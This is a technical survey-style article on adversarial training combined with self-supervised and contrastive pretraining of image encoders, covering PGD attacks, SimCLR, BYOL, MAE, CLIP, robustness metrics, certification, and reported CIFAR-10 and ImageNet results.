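# Adversarial self-supervised and contrastive pretraining for robust image representations

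## Adversarial training and self-supervised pretraining

Adversarial self-supervised pretraining is a family of methods for training image encoders, which are neural networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A small classifier or a larger system then takes this vector as input. The methods combine two older techniques. In self-supervised pretraining, an encoder learns from images without class labels by solving a task whose answer is already in the data. In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has altered slightly to make it fail. Researchers developed adversarial training for labelled images, and it relies heavily on the labels, so using it without them requires a substitute.

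The encoder matters because many systems reuse one without changing it. PaliGemma, which answers questions about pictures, combines a language model with SigLIP, a pretrained image encoder that it keeps frozen. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that adversarially training the encoder would then require retraining the whole model. Any robustness in the encoder therefore has to come from pretraining.

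### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small perturbation chosen to make a model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they compared these perturbations with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Chosen perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

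A perturbation $\delta$ usually counts as small if it changes no pixel value by more than a budget $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ using the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Each colour value in these images is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attack may raise or lower each one by at most 8.

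*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why very small changes to an image can fool a classifier. A linear unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attack moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the shift is about $96m$. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, so the typical shift grows only with the square root of $n$ and is less than $2m$ for weights of equal size.

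Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that step with a smaller stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from a random point within the budget around the image $x$ and then applies

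$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the classification loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget $B(x,\varepsilon)$. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it clips any pixel value that differs from its original by more than $\varepsilon$ to the nearest allowed value. The attacker needs full access to the network to compute the gradient.

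PGD climbs an irregular loss surface, so it might easily get stuck at a low local maximum and make a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at different points but reached similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. These results are a good empirical reason to trust PGD, but they do not prove that no worse perturbation exists.

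### Supervised adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on the attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst allowed perturbation of each training image, which PGD approximates. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Training alternates between the two, computing new perturbations at each step because the weights have changed. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, since seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to each weight update.

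In the inner problem, the attack uses the label $y$ to raise the loss by moving the image away from its correct class. The outer problem then requires the network to still predict $y$ on the altered image. Because both problems depend on $y$, the conventional attack does not apply to unlabelled data, as Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) observe in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*.

Substitutes for the inner maximisation that take less compute do poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on random noise of the same size as their attack, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits. Training on the attack itself reduced the error from 89.4% to 17.9%. But on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance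 to PGD.

Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images (clean accuracy) and 45.8% of test images under a 20-step PGD attack (robust accuracy). The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

Supervised adversarial training has improved considerably since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, but still trails the best ordinary classifier by 5.9 points on clean images. The 98 robust models in that category average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025)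 reviews scaling experiments which suggest that bigger networks and more training images keep raising robust accuracy until it plateaus near 90%. Part of the remaining shortfall arises because some images altered within the budget also fool people.

### Four ways to pretrain without labels

Self-supervised pretraining keeps the outer minimisation but replaces the label with a target taken from the data. Four versions recur in research on robust encoders, and they differ mainly in the target they use.

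SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, uses another copy of the same image. From each of $N$ images in a batch it makes two views, randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred. The two views of one image are a positive pair, and the $2(N-1)$ views of all the other images are the negatives. The encoder and a small network on top of it, the projection head, turn each view into a vector $z$. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the contrastive loss, known as InfoNCE, is

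$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near vectors from far ones. The formula has the same form as an ordinary classification loss in which the correct "class" for a view is the identity of its partner. With a batch of 8,192 images, each view has 16,382 incorrect classes. The projection head is discarded after training, leaving the encoder.

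The random alterations strongly affect what the encoder learns. Chen and colleagues suspected that with cropping alone, a network can match the two views by colour, since crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours. Recolouring removes that shortcut. With both cropping and recolouring, and a large enough encoder, a linear classifier on the frozen features reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million labelled photographs, matching a standard supervised ResNet-50.

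BYOL does without negatives. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, train an online network with weights $\theta$ to predict the output of a target network with weights $\xi$, which receives the other view of the same image. Writing $q_\theta(z_\theta)$ for the prediction and $z'_\xi$ for the target's output, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \frac{q_\theta(z_\theta)}{\|q_\theta(z_\theta)\|_2} - \frac{z'_\xi}{\|z'_\xi\|_2} \right\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(q_\theta(z_\theta), z'_\xi).$$

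Gradient steps change only $\theta$. The target's parameters $\xi$ are a slow-moving average of $\theta$, updated by $\xi \leftarrow \mu\xi + (1-\mu)\theta$, where $\mu$ rises from 0.996 to 1.

The loss does not rule out collapse, in which both networks give every image the same vector, making the loss zero and the features useless. Grill and colleagues did not observe collapse. They hypothesize that the extra prediction step $q_\theta$, which the slow-moving target keeps near-optimal, makes collapsed solutions unstable. In support, they report that a similar method with an averaged target but no such predictor collapses when trained without labelled examples.

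A masked autoencoder needs neither positive pairs nor negatives. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut an image into square patches, hide 75% of them at random, and pass only the visible quarter to the encoder. A small decoder then fills in the missing pixels. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels of a patch and $\hat{x}_i$ the decoder's guess, the loss is, up to a constant,

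$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\|\hat{x}_i - x_i\|_2^2.$$

The high share matters because a network can fill in a single missing patch by extending the lines and textures around it. After pretraining, the decoder is discarded too. The features work better with further training than when used directly. With a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), He and colleagues reached 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet by training the whole encoder further with labels, compared with 73.5% using a linear classifier on frozen features.

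CLIP takes its target from text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images with their captions and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss asks for the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption:

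$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right].$$

This loss is again InfoNCE, with a caption replacing the second view and a learned temperature. To classify an image without further training, a user feeds the class names to the text encoder and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. Whether to call this "self-supervised" is partly a matter of taste. People wrote the captions, and Radford and colleagues note that researchers who developed similar methods have described them as everything from unsupervised to supervised. But the training data has no fixed list of classes, so an attack based on class labels can't be used here either.

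### Ordinary pretraining leaves the encoder exposed

None of the four losses involves a worst case, but one might still hope for some robustness, because SimCLR and BYOL train an encoder to give similar features to views that look far more different than an image and its adversarial copy.

Kim and colleagues tested how well SimCLR representations withstand adversarial attacks. They used SimCLR to pretrain ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without labels. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features for clean images. Finally, they used 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) to attack the encoder and classifier as a single model.

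| Training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 92.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SimCLR, linear classifier | 91.25% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| Supervised adversarial | 81.63% | 44.50% | 14.47% |

SimCLR is nearly as accurate as supervised training on clean images, but under attack it correctly classifies only 63 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while random guessing would get about 1,000. A larger network does not help. With ResNet-50, accuracy falls from 92.69% on clean images to 0.07% under attack. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, SimCLR's accuracy falls from 57.46% to 0.04%.

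The likely reason is that SimCLR generates its views at random, and a random draw hardly ever produces the particular combination of pixel changes that makes a network fail. Random noise was a poor substitute for an attack for the same reason. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) attributes part of the fragility of networks to features that change greatly when the input barely changes. A contrastive loss penalises such shifts, but only for the alterations used in training.

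There is less direct evidence for the other objectives, but most of it points the same way. Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled a classifier built on a billion-parameter encoder trained on unlabeled YouTube images. They also fooled one built on an autoencoder, a forerunner of masked autoencoders, though this took a somewhat larger perturbation than their supervised networks did. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that PGD on the image input also degrades two open vision-language models, though less severely. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision lost about 10 percentage points and then held steady as the perturbations grew. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as much more robust than supervised models of equal accuracy, but they mean robustness to natural changes in the kind of image, such as sketches in place of photographs, not to attacks.

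The obvious repair is to put the min-max back. In their survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, Qi and Shah (2022) set the labelled problem beside a label-free one that has the same form, with the contrastive loss in place of the classification loss. The attack then looks for the perturbation that makes a view hardest to match with its partner. (They also point out that some researchers use adversarial pretraining to raise clean accuracy, which is a separate aim.)

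For the methods below, it is not obvious whether an encoder can learn robustness as well without labels as with them. Unlabelled images are plentiful, and robust training needs more data than ordinary training. But an attack that doesn't use class labels may use its perturbation budget on changes irrelevant to classification. A second question is which part of the objective produces the robustness, since a typical method changes several things at once: the attack, the choice of pairs, the negatives, the random augmentations, and often a final round of training with labels.

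## What makes a representation robust, and how it is measured

A classifier is robust at an image if no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. An encoder has no answer to change, only a feature vector, so its robustness has to be about how far that vector can move. For an encoder $f$ and an image $x$, let

$$r(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 .$$

The encoder is robust at $x$ with bound $r$ if $r(x) \le r$. This definition does not use labels. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) calls the average of $r(x)$ over a dataset the adversarial sensitivity score.

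### Stable features can still be useless

A collapsed encoder, which gives every image the same vector, has $r = 0$. A definition of robustness is incomplete if it counts such an encoder as perfectly robust.

Scale causes a milder version of the same problem. Dividing all the features by ten also divides $r$ by ten, yet a linear classifier with weights ten times larger would make the same decisions. So $r$ means little unless it is compared with the distances between the features of different images. A perturbed copy of $x$ stays within $r$ of $x$ in feature space, so if the features of $x$ and $x'$ are more than $2r$ apart, the copy remains closer to $x$ than to $x'$. The constant encoder fails this test because all its distances are zero.

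Stability and separation together don't make features useful. An encoder that outputs the raw pixels passes both tests without having learned anything. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, its features move by at most 8/255, while CIFAR-10 training images from different classes always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, according to earlier work that Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) cite in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. A linear classifier also needs the images of one class to lie on the same side of a boundary, with some margin.

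### From feature movement to a classifier's decision

A linear classifier gives each class $k$ a score $w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$ and picks the highest. Suppose it picks class $y$, and let $m$ be the margin by which $y$ beats another class $j$:

$$m = (w_y - w_j)\cdot f(x) + b_y - b_j .$$

A perturbation changes this margin by $(w_y - w_j)\cdot\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$. The size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the change is at most $\|w_y-w_j\|_2\, r$. The decision between the two classes therefore holds whenever

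$$m > \|w_y - w_j\|_2\; r .$$

Suppose the margin is 1.2 and the weight difference has norm 2. If $r = 0.5$, an attack can lower the margin by at most 1.0, which leaves 0.2, so the decision is safe. If $r = 0.7$, the attack might lower the margin by 1.4 and change the decision, but only if the features can move far enough in the direction that separates these two classes. If their largest movement is in some other direction, the decision may well stay the same. With ten classes, the condition has to hold against each of the other nine.

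Nern and colleagues proved this condition and tested it on two encoders from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, both with supervised adversarial training. Every test image that met the condition withstood the attack, as did some that did not. They also proved that, for the usual classification loss, an attack can raise the average loss by at most twice the largest weight norm times the average $r$. This bound is loose. With the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10 images, it allows a rise of about 8.6, while the actual attack raised the loss by 0.74.

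Their measurements also show why one shouldn't compare raw values of $r$ between encoders. On the Intel Image photo dataset, features moved farther on average in the ImageNet encoder than in the CIFAR-100 encoder (2.75 against 1.05), but the attack raised the loss less with the ImageNet encoder (0.14 against 0.47).

The classifier also affects robustness. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights in the CIFAR-10 classifier and left the encoder unchanged, the largest weight norm fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. Measuring what pretraining achieved therefore requires separating the encoder's effect from the classifier's.

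### Three finetuning protocols

Researchers measure the robustness of a pretrained encoder after one of three kinds of finetuning with labels. Standard linear finetuning (SLF) freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on clean images. Adversarial linear finetuning (ALF) also freezes the encoder but trains the classifier on adversarial images. Adversarial full finetuning (AFF) starts from the pretrained weights and trains the encoder and classifier together on labelled adversarial images.

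Luo and colleagues applied all three to RoCL, Kim and colleagues' adversarial version of SimCLR. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| RoCL on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SLF | 77.90% | 26.12% |
| ALF | 75.62% | 29.69% |
| AFF | 78.51% | 45.02% |

Standard linear finetuning (SLF) is the strictest test of pretraining. It freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on clean labeled images, so the 26.12% robust accuracy has to come from the encoder's features.

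In ALF, the classifier can learn to rely on the features that change least under attack. The encoder's features could in some sense already support the extra 3.6 points, but the classifier needed labelled adversarial images to gain them. The classifier may also adapt to one kind of attack. When Kim and colleagues made the same switch from clean to adversarial images, robust accuracy rose under the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training but fell by one or two points under $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the total change over all pixels.

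AFF accuracy is the least informative measure of pretraining, because AFF is supervised adversarial training that starts from pretrained weights. The benefit of pretraining is only the gain over labelled training alone. In the same experiments, supervised adversarial training reached 46.23% without label-free pretraining, so RoCL's 45.02% under AFF is no evidence of a benefit. AFF also makes differences between pretraining methods harder to see. ACL, the method of Jiang and colleagues, beats RoCL by 11.5 points under SLF but by only 4.4 under AFF.

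### Why weak attacks mislead

Kim and colleagues, who used 20-step PGD rather than AutoAttack, reported 40.27% robust accuracy for the same method, also with a classifier trained on clean images. That is about 14 points more than Luo and colleagues found.

Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack such as PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget, and the score counts those images as robust. Kim and colleagues tried a longer PGD search, and 100 steps lowered the accuracy only to 39.74%. But more steps may not help if a network's gradients point the attack in useless directions even though adversarial examples are close by, a problem known as gradient masking. AutoAttack guards against this because one of its four attacks uses no gradients, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it withstands all four.

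The choice of attack probably doesn't explain the whole 14-point difference. Clean accuracy also differs (83.71% for Kim and colleagues, 77.90% for Luo and colleagues), so the two teams most likely tested different trained networks. When Luo and colleagues ran both attacks on ACL, accuracy was 40.44% under 20-step PGD and 37.62% under AutoAttack, a gap of about three points. That is still enough to change the ranking of methods with similar scores, and a PGD figure from one paper is not comparable with an AutoAttack figure from another.

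### Measures that need no labels

SLF, ALF and AFF all test an encoder on one labelled task, although people may use it for many others. An attacker may not know which task the encoder is used for. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, consider an attacker who can download a public encoder but has no access to the private classifier built on it. This attacker can still alter a photograph of a cat until its features resemble those of a dog, in the hope that the classifier will label it a dog.

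They propose several measures that compare an attack's effect with the distances between ordinary images, which takes care of the scale problem:

- The universal quantile is the share of image pairs whose features lie no further apart than those of an image and its attacked copy.
- Breakaway risk is the probability that the worst perturbation of an image brings it closer to a randomly chosen other image than to its own original.
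- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images whose closest clean image, out of the whole dataset, is still their own original.
- Overlap risk concerns pairs of images, each attacked so as to resemble the other. It is the probability that the attacked second image ends up closer to the first image's original features than the attacked first image does.

They estimated these for MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder similar to SimCLR, before and after briefly finetuning it adversarially with its own contrastive loss and no labels. The universal quantile below is the median for a 50-step attack with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255).

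| | MoCo v2 | After label-free adversarial finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Universal quantile (lower is better) | 99.90% | 3.40% |
| Breakaway risk (lower is better) | 0.254% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.00% | 64.40% |
| Overlap risk (lower is better) | 91.80% | 0.00% |
| Clean ImageNet accuracy, linear classifier | 67% | 57% |
| Successful cat–dog impersonations, 3 attack steps | 34.20% | 15.20% |
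| Successful cat–dog impersonations, 50 attack steps | 76.43% | 71.89% |

Before finetuning, an attack typically moved an image's features further than the distance between almost any two unrelated photographs. The breakaway risk of 0.254% is the chance that one random image is closer to the attacked image than the original is. Although this chance is small, a dataset of thousands nearly always contains some image that is closer, which is why nearest-neighbour accuracy was zero.

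Which encoder is best depends on the measure. Among six self-supervised encoders without adversarial training, AMDIM had the highest breakaway risk but the lowest overlap risk.

The impersonation results are a more serious problem. Finetuning cut overlap risk from 91.80% to zero, yet a 50-step attack still fooled a cat–dog classifier 72% of the time. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that the successful images now had visible distortions. That helps if a person checks the images, but the classifier was still wrong. This is probably because the attack only has to move a cat's features across the classifier's boundary, which may be much closer than the features of any particular dog. Good label-free scores rule out the worst confusions between images but do not guarantee a margin for any given task.

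### Certifying a contrastive encoder

All these estimates of risk depend on attacks, and so does any practical estimate of $r$. An attack finds a large movement of the features, but not necessarily the largest, so using its size in the margin condition doesn't give a guarantee.

Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, make this objection to robust accuracy and add two more. It requires labels to judge an encoder that learned without them, and it leaves unclear whether the encoder or the classifier produced the robustness. Their alternative takes an image $x^+$ and a negative $x^-$ and asks for the smallest perturbation that makes $x^+$ more similar to $x^-$ than to its own original. They call the size of this perturbation the robust radius. A perturbed image $x'$ is still safe if

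$$\left(\frac{f(x^+)}{\|f(x^+)\|_2}-\frac{f(x^-)}{\|f(x^-)\|_2}\right)\cdot f(x') > 0 ,$$

which is the comparison of the two cosine similarities after rearranging. The vector in brackets depends only on the clean images, so it stays fixed during the attack. The formula is then just a two-class linear classifier on top of the encoder, and existing software for verifying labelled classifiers works on it without labels.

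Computing the radius exactly is NP-hard, so Wang and Liu compute a lower bound, the certified radius. A verifier called CROWN bounds the values that the network can produce from any image altered by up to a given amount. If the lower bound on the final score is above zero, no attack of that size can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

In small convolutional networks pretrained with RoCL on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stronger training attacks led to larger certified radii and higher robust accuracy for classifiers on top of the encoders. For one CIFAR-10 encoder, about 90% of 500 test images had an average radius between 0.044 and 0.093, or roughly 11/255 to 24/255. These radii exceed the usual budget of 8/255, but a classifier wouldn't necessarily get 90% robust accuracy, because turning one image into another particular image is usually harder than pushing it over the nearest class boundary.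 Vague images had smaller radii than clear ones.

Wang and Liu prove that an encoder's robust radius is an upper limit on the robust radius of a linear classifier trained on its features. A large encoder radius therefore allows a robust classifier but does not guarantee one. The proof relies on a statistical model of the distances between an image and its nearest negatives, so it is less conclusive than the margin argument, though the average certified radii in their experiments agree with it.

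Verifying a network this way also requires its weights. *REaaS* (2023) considers a client who pays to use someone else's encoder over the internet and therefore can't run CROWN on the complete system. The client can instead use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and counts how often each class is predicted. Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, but its guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied smoothing to classifiers on their much larger MoCo v2 encoders. At the larger radii, label-free adversarial finetuning tripled the share of images that they could certify as correctly classified.

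### Segmentation, depth and retrieval

People use encoders for much more than classification. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested them on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and depth estimation, which predicts each pixel's distance from the camera. They used DINO instead of SimCLR because SimCLR's features were too poor for these tasks. In DINO, one network learns to match a slowly averaged copy of itself, much as in BYOL. For the robust version, they finetuned DINO with DeACL, a label-free method that pulls the features of adversarial images towards those of clean ones.

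Each system was attacked in two ways, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255. One attack moves the features as far as possible without using the task, and the other uses PGD to maximise the task error. Each table cell gives the result for ordinary DINO first and the DeACL version second.

| Task and dataset | No attack | Attack on features | Attack on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
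| Classification accuracy, STL-10 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.83 | 0.00 → 0.23 |
| Segmentation overlap, PASCAL VOC | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Segmentation overlap, Cityscapes | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth (lower is better) | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

The finetuned encoder looks fairly robust under attacks on its features, but less so under attacks on the task. The margin argument suggests that this is because a feature attack moves the features as far as possible in any direction, which may be one the classifier ignores. A task attack pushes them across the decision boundary, which may take only a small movement. Accuracy under a feature attack is therefore a poor estimate of robust accuracy.

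This benchmark can't show whether robustness in classification carries over to other tasks, because the encoders gained so little of it. Only STL-10 showed a real gain, and Kowalczuk and colleagues think this is because its images come from ImageNet, which they also used for finetuning. They also tried only one defence, and finetuned with a budget of 4/255, half the budget they used in testing. Still, an encoder with 23% robust accuracy on STL-10 had almost none on segmentation, and its depth estimates under a task attack hardly improved. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest adversarial finetuning for each intended task, but much of the appeal of a single robust encoder is that it would make this unnecessary.

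Robustness can drop even when an encoder is transferred from one classification dataset to another. Kim and colleagues measured 40.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, but 18.62% with one pretrained on CIFAR-100.

Vulnerability carries over to downstream tasks more easily than robustness does. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) use only the encoder to craft adversarial images, making each image's features as different as possible from the original's. They report that these images disrupt a wide range of tasks, whereas images crafted against one task have limited effect on others. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that a task-agnostic attack substantially increases the depth-estimation error of models built on DINOv2, DINO's successor.

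Both of these studies attack encoders that had no adversarial training, so they don't show how well a robust encoder would do at retrieval, which means searching a collection for the images most similar to a query. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's nearest-neighbour accuracy measures a simple version of this task, in which a search with an attacked copy of an image should return the original first. Label-free adversarial training raised that accuracy from zero to 64.40%. Retrieval ranks images by the distance between their features, so a bound on how far features move applies to it without a classifier in between.

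## Self-supervised tasks added to supervised adversarial training

The earliest work to combine self-supervision with adversarial training kept the labels and added a self-supervised task to the supervised one. A network can instead train on the self-supervised task alone and use labels only later, or never. If adding the self-supervised task raises robust accuracy, most of the robustness may still come from the labels, so the gain is not evidence that an encoder can become robust without them.

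### Predicting rotations beside the labels

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, gave a classifier a second output layer, or head, which takes the same feature vector as the classification head and predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The training program sets the rotation, so this task needs no human labelling. The researchers reasoned that texture may be enough to recognise a zebra but not to tell which way up it is, so the extra task should push the network to learn shapes.

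In each training step, PGD first turns an image $x$ into an adversarial image $x'$. The classification head then predicts the class of $x'$, and the rotation head predicts the angle of each of its four rotated copies. The network's weights change to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(y,\,p(y\mid x');\theta\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SS}}(x';\theta),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SS}}(x';\theta) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(r,\,p_{\mathrm{rot}}(r\mid R_r(x'));\theta\big).$$

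Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $R_r$ rotates the image by the angle $r$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary supervised adversarial training. During training, the attack perturbs the image to raise both losses at once. At test time it targets only the classification head, because the rotation head does not affect the predicted class.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the rotation head raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.8% to 50.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. Robust accuracy was the same under a 100-step attack, and SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients, revealed no hidden weakness. The gain was only 1.22 points when the rotation head was added to TRADES, a stronger form of supervised adversarial training that penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and its attacked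 copy.

### Pretraining on puzzles, then finetuning with labels

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, separated the two tasks in time. (This is a different team from the one behind SimCLR.) Their network first learns a self-supervised task under attack, without class labels, and then goes through finetuning with labels. They tried three tasks:

- Rotation is the four-way guess described above.
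- Jigsaw cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, and the network has to identify the permutation.
- Selfie hides some patches, and the network has to pick the patch that belongs in a hidden position.

All three tasks are classification problems whose labels need no human annotation, so PGD works on them unchanged. For rotation, PGD searches for the small perturbation that most increases the network's loss in predicting the angle.

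Chen and colleagues then compared pairings of pretraining and finetuning on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 whose first three blocks of layers came from pretraining. "Partial" finetuning freezes those blocks and trains the later layers with labels, which makes it a looser test than SLF or ALF. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Pretraining | Finetuning with labels | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
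|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, full | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, full | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, full | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, partial | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Adversarial | Clean, partial | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
| Adversarial | Clean, full | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Nearly all the robustness comes from adversarial finetuning, which reaches 47.22% robust accuracy without pretraining. Pretraining adds 2.4 to 3.8 points. Full finetuning on clean images removes any robustness the encoder had.

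The attack during pretraining contributes little or nothing to the final result. Averaged over the three tasks, ordinary pretraining leads to 50.8% and adversarial pretraining to 50.4%. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the attack with random smoothing, a noise-based defence, and got between 50.2% and 51.3%. They say the main benefit of robust pretraining is faster finetuning, which took 46 to 50 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 99. But finetuning took only 45 to 60 epochs after ordinary pretraining, so most of the speedup doesn't depend on the attack either.

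Chen and colleagues found that networks pretrained on different tasks have different weaknesses. Attacks made against the Selfie network fooled it on 49% of test images but fooled each of the other two on only about 39%, and not always on the same images. For the ensemble variant, they therefore trained one encoder on all three tasks together, with an added loss term that favours input gradients at right angles to each other, so that attacks on the three tasks change the image in different directions. After adversarial full finetuning, this gave 52.22% robust accuracy, against 51.05% for Selfie alone, but clean accuracy fell from 86.02% to 83.00%. Without the added term, joint pretraining did worse than Selfie or rotation alone.

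Their highest figure, 54.64%, came from averaging the predictions of three separately pretrained and finetuned networks. This takes three times as much compute to run, and some of the gain probably comes from the averaging rather than the pretraining.

### Why the frozen features are fragile

In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) evaluated the three-task encoder on the stricter SLF test, using a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 16.07% on CIFAR-10 and 4.17% on CIFAR-100. In the same test, an encoder from supervised adversarial training reached 42.22% and 19.53%, and ACL, a contrastive method, reached 39.13% and 16.33%.

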